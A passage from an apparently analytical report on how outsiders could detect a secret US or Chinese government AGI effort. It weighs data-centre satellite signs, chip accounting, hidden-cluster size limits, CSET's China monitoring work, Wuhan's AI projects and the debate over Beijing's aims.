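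The sequence can also run out of order. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis began operating in January 2026, but the Tennessee Valley Authority announced its grid connection only around the end of November (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The company had been using gas turbines, and in February environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines that allegedly had no permits. Someone who watched only for grid connections would have found the site about ten months late, long after neighbours and campaigners had noticed it.

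A data centre on federal land would leave fewer local records, because it normally needs no county zoning vote. Federal sites must still follow air pollution law, but the president can exempt one for a year at a time if he finds this to be in the country's paramount interest. He must report exemptions to Congress every January. An exemption for a site with hundreds of megawatts of new turbines would be worth investigating.

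Renting is the fastest way for a government to get computing capacity with companies' consent. On 5 June 2026, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October, four months later (Heffernan, *SpaceX*). A government that already has a cloud contract could start sooner. It would also need to approach very few companies. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Compulsory allocation could be almost as fast, but suppliers would see the order and other customers would notice the delays.

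### What the US government has

El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips and draws about 30 megawatts. It mainly simulates nuclear weapons, so that the United States can maintain them without test explosions. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two more machines, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners. Equinox would have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and start in the first half of 2026. Solstice would have 100,000. Companies would pay for part of the work and share the computing capacity, so the government would not control all of it.

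The government has also offered land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres and power plants. That October the Air Force invited developers to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Under the Air Force's terms, the developer pays for construction and rents the land at market value.

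These offers to lease government sites for data centres are weak evidence of a state AGI effort. Developers wanted sites with power and little local opposition, and the administration wanted data centres built quickly. A guarded base would suit a secret project, but it would also suit any company worried about theft. The terms of each lease matter more than the location. Rent alone doesn't reserve any computing capacity for the government, but a clause in the lease could reserve a large share of it or let officials take it over in an emergency.

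The government's largest computing capacity may end up in commercial clouds built for secret work. Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2014, and Microsoft has a similar one. In November 2025 Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions, with construction starting in 2026. That is roughly the capacity of the largest private AI data centre today. The $9 billion that spy agencies reportedly sought in May would pay for about 180 megawatts if they spent all of it on new data centres, at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt.

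The ordinary explanation for Amazon's plan is that many agencies want to run AI on secret data and Amazon wants to sell them the means to do it. But the plan would also solve a state AGI effort's hardest supply problem without a new programme or building. How Amazon arranges the chips would be a useful sign of their purpose. Agencies that mainly run finished models can use chips scattered over several regions, but a large training run works best with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, connected by very fast links. A single huge cluster would therefore be harder to explain as a service for many separate agencies.

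### Model weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The company installed the model's weights that year, and the laboratory later moved the machine to a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons, could then use the model on secret problems.

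A government laboratory with the model's weights on its own machine can keep running the model even if its connection to OpenAI is cut, whereas an ordinary chatbot subscriber depends on the company's servers for every answer. Depending on the contract, the laboratory might also be able to train the model further on secret data.

But Venado is far too small to train the model's successor. It has 2,560 chips of the H100 generation. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The weights are therefore good evidence that OpenAI and the weapons laboratories cooperate closely, but weak evidence of a state AGI effort. Weights from an unreleased OpenAI model, on a machine with a hundred times as many chips, would be stronger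 evidence of such an effort.

### Could a state machine train a frontier model?

Chips differ in speed, so the comparison uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts a quantity of any chip to this unit by dividing the chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, each of El Capitan's chips equals roughly one H100, and each Blackwell chip equals at least 2.3.

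| Machine or job | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,600 | 0.2% |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 4% |
| Solstice, as announced | 230,000 | 21% |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 100% |
| Largest training run in late 2027, if trends hold | 2.5 million | about 230% |

The Colossus 2 figure is Epoch AI's June 2026 projection of the site's size in July. The last row is from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025).

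El Capitan could train a capable model. In 100 days at 40% of top speed, it would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, around seven times the common estimate for GPT-4. But the training would halt its weapons simulations for more than three months, which its users at three laboratories would notice. The model would also probably fall short of the best models of late 2026, because their developers have much larger machines and use most of their computing for experiments rather than the final training run.

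Solstice would come closer, at about a fifth of Colossus 2. A government willing to stay a year or two behind the leading companies could do serious work with it, since better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. To lead, a government would need several times more computing capacity, and the quickest way to get it would be through the companies that already have it. The small size of known state machines is therefore fair evidence against a government laboratory that competes with the frontier developers, but it doesn't change the likelihood of an effort run through contracts.

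### Finding the building

Analysts searching satellite images for data centres usually look for cooling equipment, because chips turn the power they use into heat. They can estimate a site's capacity from the number and size of its chillers and cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) finds candidate sites through company announcements, news and social media, then checks them against images, permits and company disclosures. In November it ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

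These figures are estimates of IT power, the capacity to power the computing hardware. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts. Despite this uncertainty, satellite images can be used to correct a company's own account. After Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had started up at 1 gigawatt, images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to the trade report ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

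A finished building may be empty, so analysts also look for signs of use. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists a building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia as operational partly because the cooling fans were turning. Satellites capture each colour a moment apart, so a moving fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Thermal images can show that equipment is warm, though many satellites' resolution is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring buildings. Landsat 8, a public satellite, has a thermal resolution of 100 metres, while the commercial HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 metres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026).

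The same study concludes that a rich state could probably hide a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, at great cost and with long delays, but that this is a comparatively unlikely choice. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the construction and maintenance than the running machines.

Power records can reveal a site that images miss. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings draw much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so a utility can't be sure that a steady load comes from AI. Outsiders also need the utility's help to get the records, which a government could forbid.

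A sudden rise in server imports would show that a country is getting more machines, but trade data offer little evidence of who will use them. US import statistics show the value of servers and the country they came from, but not the buyer. Public shipping records mainly cover sea cargo, and expensive AI servers often arrive by air or, from factories in Mexico, by truck.

Only people who work at a site can explain its purpose directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because they can test many kinds of claim, including those about how developers train their models. Vladimir Pasechnik gave Western governments this kind of evidence about Soviet biological weapons. But a technician who replaces failed chips may know little about what the chips are used for.

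### How small a hidden site could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, studied whether countries could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They tried to establish how small a computing facility would have to be to escape detection. They divided enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure that new chips enter the monitoring system, and finding existing chips outside it. They then sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals by task and asked whether each would still work on progressively smaller facilities. They concluded that, as facilities got smaller, finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail.

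| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power | What shows outside | Chance of detection if nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | High | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high | Might escape detection |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower | Lower still |
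| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Almost none from outside | Almost none from outside |

The sharp drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents is due to cooling. A site of that capacity fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling looks like that of any hotel or supermarket.

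The 10-megawatt limit rests on little evidence. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images, which recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also found little research on deliberate concealment, so the last column of the table is the least certain.

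For a state AGI effort, the upper rows matter most. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 9% of Colossus 2's capacity and 4% of what the largest training run might use in late 2027. A state could add more sites, because Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work almost like a single one. But each extra site could be found by outsiders and would add employees who might reveal the effort.

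### Counting chips made against chips found

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies can make the chips. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging they need, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could monitor these companies' factories under a treaty, but without one, outsiders have to estimate production from what the companies tell their investors.

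Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. They start with 20.2 million chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Smaller known owners and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |

They think researchers could also trace much of the last two groups, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, though that figure is a rough judgement.

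The study's figures are in H100-equivalents, although it calls them chips. Epoch AI reports the same 20.2 million as a measure of computing capacity, and one Blackwell chip counts as more than two units. The missing million units could therefore be a million H100s or about 400,000 Blackwells.

The power needed to run chips held for the state depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and a million need 1.3 gigawatts. Teague and colleagues include more networking equipment and get about 150 megawatts per 100,000, while Koopmanschap and Barten round down to 100 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Colossus 2, for example, has about 946 megawatts of IT power for the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or 860 megawatts per million.

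Even at the lower figure, a single site holding the missing million would rank among the three largest AI data centres that Epoch knows of. It would need a substation and cooling plant to match, and probably a few thousand construction workers. Such a site would have been hard to keep out of satellite images and local news.

The missing chips also have more ordinary explanations. The owners grouped as "Other" in Epoch AI's *FAQ* include dozens of small cloud companies, businesses that buy their own machines, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Chip makers count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers, and the chips may wait weeks or months before anyone switches them on. The totals are also estimates, and a 5% error in the 20.2 million would be about a million chips.

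Koopmanschap and Barten use one million H100-equivalents as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A secret government laboratory could not have bought several million by the end of 2025 without leaving a gap in the accounts, but it could have bought 100,000, which would be only 0.5% of the total.

The limit applies only to chips that nobody can trace. A government that rents from Amazon uses chips that Epoch has already traced to Amazon. Chip accounting can therefore help rule out a large secret laboratory, but not a secret rental contract, however large.

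### Whose work runs inside

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch had traced 78% of capacity to an owner in the figures above, but the July study places only 15% in identified sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put that share at 44% across 86 sites by September, after the institute expanded the project. Most of the increase probably reflects more searching, which suggests that many sites remain unmapped only because nobody has looked for them yet.

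Outsiders can sometimes learn who occupies a data centre from local permits. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes a campus of 16 buildings in Henrico County, Virginia, with 921 megawatts of capacity. Its owner, QTS, does not name its tenants. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, read 774 county permits and found Meta's name on five buildings and Microsoft's on four. It names no tenant for the other seven, and a permit in Microsoft's name doesn't show which of Microsoft's customers uses the machines.

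Even the largest sites can lack a publicly known user. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, more than three times the size of Colossus 2, but listed neither an owner nor a user for the chips. Data-centre landlords routinely keep tenants confidential, so the missing names are very weak evidence of a government customer, although the listing would look the same if there were one.

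A single building can also serve several users at once. Suppose an agency rented 100,000 H100s inside New Carlisle, drawing 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's power ranges from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the agency's share would be well within the margin of error. Changes in power use would not reveal it either, because large sites typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, by Epoch's estimate. Neither images from above nor heat measurements would distinguish the agency's chips from a company's.

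ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing without something like the identity checks that banks make on customers. Similar records would show how computing is used in the United States, but cloud companies hold them and must keep their customers' information confidential.

### Signs of a quiet reservation

Commercial records might show who uses the chips where images cannot. Listed companies report on their capacity and large contracts. According to Heffernan, SpaceX's quarterly filing of 4 August 2026 reported that its AI business had 1.4 gigawatts of installed chips at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier. This figure is the rated power of each chip multiplied by the number of chips, so it measures how much SpaceX had installed but not how much was running or for whom.

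US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer supplies at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name the customer. The rules count the whole federal government as one customer. Amazon takes in roughly $700 billion a year, so the government could pay it more than $60 billion a year without reaching the threshold. A smaller cloud company would reach it at a much lower amount. If a smaller company reported a large new unnamed customer, and no AI developer claimed the capacity, the filing would be weak evidence that the customer was the government.

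Leases make it easier for a customer to go unnoticed. At the end of 2025, the five largest cloud and internet companies had signed $662 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to a Moody's count cited by Cleanview. One lease for a government project would be hard to pick out of that total.

Customers who can't get chips are even weaker evidence. Cloud companies have complained of shortages for years because demand grew faster than they could build, and a government reservation would only make the same shortage worse. A customer losing capacity it already had would be stronger evidence. According to Heffernan, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 chips, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If SpaceX ended such a profitable lease early and named no new tenant, a commercial explanation would be hard to find. A dispute between the companies could also end the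 lease, but then SpaceX would have good reason to advertise for a new tenant.

Developers have many reasons to use a model internally without selling it, though some people also suspect a government role when they do. Developers have always done this for a while before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after months of testing. A company may also hold back a model because it costs too much to run, is unsafe, or is most valuable to the company's own researchers.

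How long a developer delays its products and who pays for its computing are stronger evidence than the delay itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing each leading developer has, often from power capacity and spending, because the companies rarely disclose their chips. These estimates are too rough to reveal a hidden project inside a company with many products, but they might be good enough for a company that had stopped releasing products altogether. Renting Colossus 1 alone would cost a developer $15 billion a year, and if the developer sold nothing, its investors or a government would have to pay.

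## Reading the signs in China

Chinese officials routinely plan, fund and supervise advanced industries, so many signs that would stand out in the United States are ordinary in China. The newsletter ChinaTalk notes that several state-led funds invested in Zhipu, a leading AI developer, in March 2025, and that Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence before opening it to the public. A government stake in a frontier developer or a compulsory licence for chatbots would be worth investigating in the United States, but in China both show only that officials think AI is important and want control over it.

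Likelihood ratios for such signs are therefore close to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Chinese government would publish a national AI plan backed by state money 98% of the time if it had a large AGI effort and 95% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the plan would then raise a 10% probability of an effort to only 10.3%. If the chances in the United States were 80% and 40%, a similar plan there would raise a 10% probability to 18%.

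China also has small state AGI efforts that officials have publicly announced. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), as Johnson (2025) recounts in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Its task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer-vision researcher who had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI fits the definition of a state AGI effort because a government supplied its goal and much of its support. It is harder to tell whether China is also running a concentrated programme, with enough chips, money and researchers to compete with the frontier developers.

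### How officials word the goal

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead the Communist Party, sets broad priorities at its meetings and at study sessions where experts brief its members. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that by mid-2022 only three of the 70-odd study sessions under Xi Jinping had covered a specific technology, one of them AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns priorities into national plans. Ministries fund projects and set standards, while provinces and cities compete for companies with subsidies, computing capacity and prizes. Local officials are expected to copy the Politburo's wording, so a phrase it uses once can reappear in hundreds of local documents. Those documents are weak evidence of anything beyond the original phrase.

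The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". After reading hundreds of Chinese documents, Hannas and colleagues concluded that the term usually refers to more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. So an official who promises to develop 通用人工智能 may mean a machine that can do any intellectual job, or a chatbot that translates and writes code.

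Two similar terms are less ambiguous. 强人工智能 ("strong AI") usually implies something close to human intelligence. By 2018, researchers at the army's Academy of Military Sciences had called for more work on strong AI for future weapons. 通用大模型 ("general large model") normally means a chatbot-style model, not one trained for a single industry.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | "General AI" models and theory, as one research topic among many |
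| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Breakthroughs at the frontier of AI, without the term |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting | Development of 通用人工智能 |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | "New paths" to 通用人工智能, including robots and brain-like systems |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Winning the advantage in AI, from basic theory to chips |
| April 2025 | Shanghai city government | A list of subfields of 通用人工智能 |
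| June 2025 | Industry ministry | General large models for manufacturing |
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" policy | AI agents throughout the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |

The term "general artificial intelligence" appears most often in city and provincial documents, where it can mean almost anything. In December 2023 the inland city of Ulanqab held a contest under that name that drew more than 120 companies, and a similar one in Wuhu drew over 300 teams. Searching Chinese documents for the term is therefore a poor way to detect an effort to build AGI, just as searching American documents for "superintelligence" has been since President Trump applied that word to all AI.

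### CSET's monitoring system

Hannas and his co-authors work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In July 2022 they proposed a permanent system for tracking China's progress towards general AI from public sources, and built a prototype. They called the system a "watchboard". It resembles the indicator lists that Cynthia Grabo used to watch for surprise attacks, which covered steps that armies had taken before. Nobody has built AGI, so Hannas and his colleagues had no past steps to list. They aimed more modestly to record who in China was taking what steps towards it.

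The first step was a database of organizations and people. It covered about 30 institutions working on large AI models, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers. It also included Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes and people who had published relevant papers in Chinese journals.

Next they wrote three lists. The first has general indicators, such as growing budgets, concentrations of computing capacity, secret programmes and the disappearance of important researchers or whole lines of research. It also includes a rise in the breeding of monkeys for research, which might suggest more work on brains. The second has research topics that deserve attention, and the third has keywords in English and Chinese. Software would regularly search the database, a large collection of scientific papers, and news and web pages for the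 keywords, and analysts would review the results.

The keywords range from "intelligence explosion" and "mind uploading" to "transfer learning" and "natural language understanding". Machine-learning researchers everywhere write about the last two, so a rise in matches might mean only that China was doing more AI research. Hannas and colleagues planned to have outside experts help weight the terms.

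Xiamen University's "artificial brain" project ended in 2011, and a 2017 survey of AGI programmes removed the university from its list. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, they found a new AI institute, a professor who described one technical problem as the key to AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with researchers at the technology company Tencent. They did not find an active AGI programme, but called that "likely a distinction without a difference". However, whether an active programme exists is the main thing to establish when looking for a state AGI effort. Joint papers with Tencent are also common at Chinese universities with strong computer science departments.

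The CSET team's failure to notice two events in Wuhan in May 2021 was more instructive. That month, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the electronics company Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", and a large computing centre opened in the city. The team had already seen a grant of $10.2 million to a Wuhan brain-mapping scientist, more than 80 times the average for similar projects, but had set it aside as an outlier. Nobody had hidden any of this, but outsiders missed it because they were not watching Wuhan.

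The full system would have needed about 11 staff, and it seems that no institution ever took it on permanently. CSET's *Summary of China’s Cognitive AI Research* describes a follow-up study from 2023 as a "one-shot" effort in search of a long-term sponsor. That December, Hannas and Chang (2023) told senators in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* that no country outside China had a robust, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 qualified analysts who could read Chinese, whereas China had some 100,000 people following foreign technology. Congressional committees liked the idea of a national centre but could not agree on who would own it. CSET continues to publish separate studies that draw on budgets, patents and recruitment in its *Peer Watch* series. In December 2025 its researchers were still asking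 for more monitoring.

### What the Wuhan project shows about scale

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) covers the city that CSET had missed earlier. By then two state-backed groups were working there. The Institute of Automation and Huawei were supplying local companies with computing capacity and a large model called Zidong Taichu. An institute led by Peking University, with BIGAI's director as its chief scientist, was building a "large-scale social simulator". This is a virtual city in which millions of simulated people interact, so that officials can test policies and get early warning of problems. The simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024.

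Hannas and colleagues at CSET see Wuhan as a test of a different route to AGI. American developers mostly train models on huge amounts of stored text and images. The Wuhan researchers want AI to learn by acting in a real or simulated environment, guided by built-in values, and they expect general intelligence to emerge from this. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system nationwide if it succeeds.

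Wuhan's computing capacity is modest. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops (400 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in September 2024 and served some 300 companies. One Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that Chinese AI centres usually quote, so the centre equals roughly 400 H100s, less than a sixth of the Venado machine at Los Alamos. Hannas and colleagues report that the entire city was projected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, the highest projection for any Chinese city. That is about 30,000 H100s, or less than 3% of Colossus 2, and it would be spread over many centres with different owners.

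Wuhan is therefore good evidence that Chinese state bodies fund work they describe as AGI, and fairly good evidence that this work was small in scale in 2025. The figures would be less reassuring if AGI needed little computing. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and an effort that succeeded with that approach would not need hundreds of thousands of chips. But no such approach has yet produced a leading general model. A city government also has more ordinary reasons to want a simulator that tracks crowds and the spread of opinions, and calling it AGI may help attract funding.

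The same doubt applies to embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles or simulated bodies. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a path to AGI and lists some 20 official documents and events from 2023 to 2025 that promote it. One is a national guide that grades such systems in stages, with AGI as the last. Another is a Beijing city plan to deploy about 10,000 robots by 2027 and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan, nearly $14 billion. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, discusses the same policies mainly as an experiment in spreading AI through the economy. Deploying robots is consistent with either reading. The grading guide fits the first reading better, but it sets a standard and doesn't commit anyone to reaching the final stage.

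### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the strongest case that Beijing is serious about AGI. He argues that AGI moved from a distant research topic in 2017 to part of national planning by 2025. On his account, the Communist Party wants wide use of AI for growth and political legitimacy, and advances at the frontier so that China has technology no foreign government can cut off. He expects the state to supply computing centres, research money and standards, and companies such as Alibaba to turn the results into products.

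Johnson relies heavily on inference for his most important points. He concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech, and he calls Xi's 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". He quotes a line about general large models from the industry ministry's June 2025 meeting, but any country with a chatbot industry might want such models in its factories. None of the phrases he quotes from the August 2025 policy includes 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. His theory is also hard to disprove, because if frontier research and everyday applications both count as the pursuit of AGI, almost any AI policy would fit it.

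Sceptics think that Beijing's main aim is to make existing industries more productive. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race misleading. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

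In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an anonymous contributor's account of the disagreement, written as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The two first disagree about what the Politburo meant in April 2023. The Believer thinks its members must have had human-level AI in mind, since everyone was discussing it after ChatGPT. The Skeptic points out that a couple of months later the Party newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term by contrasting AI that does many tasks with AI that does one. Party newspapers often clarify official language, so the explanation is good evidence of what the term meant in 2023, but weaker evidence for later years. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a state laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI.

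The Believer and the Skeptic also disagree about what state funding shows. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion a year. The Believer sees this as a sign of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money also covers chips, robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and that cautious state banks will decide who gets it. The industry ministry funded projects labelled as AGI, but those projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips each.

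The Skeptic's best argument is about computing capacity, because it rests on how people used scarce resources. The Believer says that American export controls explain why China had no clusters of 100,000 chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but left them "smeared like peanut butter on a bagel" across many small sites. Export controls limit how many chips a country has, but don't prevent its government from moving them to one place. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, but would reconsider if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and changed their public tone.

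The Skeptic has weaker arguments against the companies' own statements. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the developer DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and his counterparts at Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have made similar claims. Some of them probably mean it, since DeepSeek's parent company funded its research without outside investors. Others also use the term as a slogan. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal while announcing $52 billion of spending on AI and cloud computing, which Alibaba sells. A company's ambitions are poor evidence of its government's, though Johnson cites another of Wu's statements as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

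### Evidence from 2026

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, offers evidence both for and against a Chinese mobilization to build AGI. The plan includes embodied AI, according to American Affairs. A secondary account on the website Observatory Agent Phenomenology says it also commits to "hyper-scale" computing clusters with cheap electricity and supports open-source AI. If officials build clusters large enough for frontier training, one of the Skeptic's main arguments will no longer hold. But the same account lists AI alongside 6G mobile networks, quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and a government planning a secret lead in AGI would have little reason to promote open-source models.

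The clusters would extend a state programme that already favours spreading computing across the country. Under a policy called "east data, west compute", companies send data from the rich coastal cities to be stored and processed inland, where power is cheaper. China's eight national hubs for this are meant to make better use of land and electricity, so a new government-planned data centre in the west is very weak evidence of an AGI programme.

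AI development is also dispersed. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers in a competitive field and described recent models that anyone could download. Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3 model for download in July, apparently without close official scrutiny, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Officials who wanted a concentrated programme would probably have started by merging some of these companies or moving chips between them.

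A few signs point in the other direction. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Later that month Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, though he also praised openness. ChinaTalk then asked its staff what would happen when a Chinese company built a model that matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. In one scenario, which would effectively be a concentrated programme, the state would keep the model for itself, pressure other developers to give up computing capacity, and have the model's developer build more models to order. Three of the staff put the chance of this at 10%, 15% and 20%, while the fourth, Irene Zhang, thought it the most likely outcome at 45%.

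Zhang cites China's nuclear, missile and satellite programmes, which the state kept highly secret in their early years, building whole industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from foreign governments. She argues that a model would be easier to hide than a mine or factory, because so many companies already train AI and nobody knows exactly how much computing capacity China has. Staffing would be difficult because leading Chinese AI researchers form a small circle, many have worked abroad, and officials might not trust them with secrets, so she expects the state to absorb part of an existing company rather than build a new laboratory. Her colleagues mostly doubt that officials would take over work that private companies are doing well.

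### The hidden chip machine

A recent programme shows how well China can keep a large technical project secret. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print the tiny circuits of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and, at the time of the report, could produce extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

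Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the engineers were building or that they were there. One engineer recruited from ASML was surprised to receive an identity card with a false name. Inside, he recognized former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Huawei, which helped coordinate thousands of engineers across the country, kept its teams apart. Some team members slept at work during the week and had limited use of their phones.

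Reuters reports that the team finished the prototype in early 2025, so the machine stayed out of the news for most of a year. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He seems not to have known how far the team had got, though he may still be right about a commercial machine, since people close to the project think 2030 is a realistic date for working chips. The wider government drive for chip self-sufficiency had been running for six years, but Reuters doesn't report when the secret work in Shenzhen began.

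Two people with knowledge of the project revealed it anonymously, and others confirmed parts of their account. Chinese authorities did not respond to questions, so the story still depends on those sources. The reporters also found traces of the project in public records. Official documents from 2019 offered chip experts signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. A former ASML department head and his team in Shanghai had filed eight patents on the light source in 18 months. A state optics institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and auction sites listed old ASML equipment.

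Outsiders could have found all of these traces earlier, but each was also consistent with China's public policy of making more chips at home. China had announced the goal but hidden the site, the staff and the progress. Outsiders who followed the policy would have known that China wanted the machine but misjudged how close it was, much as American analysts misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb.

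An AGI programme would be easier to hide in some ways, because it would not need a one-off machine or parts from a single foreign supplier, and its data centre could look like any other. Its staff would be harder to hide. Many of the Shenzhen recruits had recently retired, so few people would have wondered where they were, but colleagues would soon notice if leading AI researchers disappeared. Absences from foreign conferences are already a less informative sign, however, because some Chinese developers reportedly limit travel.

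### Telling a programme from a policy

Broad industrial policy spreads resources, because ministries, provinces and companies all want a share. A concentrated programme takes resources away from some of them.

| Subject | Broad industrial policy | Concentrated AGI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | In many cities, serving hundreds of users | At one or two sites, serving one training team |
| Developers | Several compete | One receives its rivals' chips or researchers |
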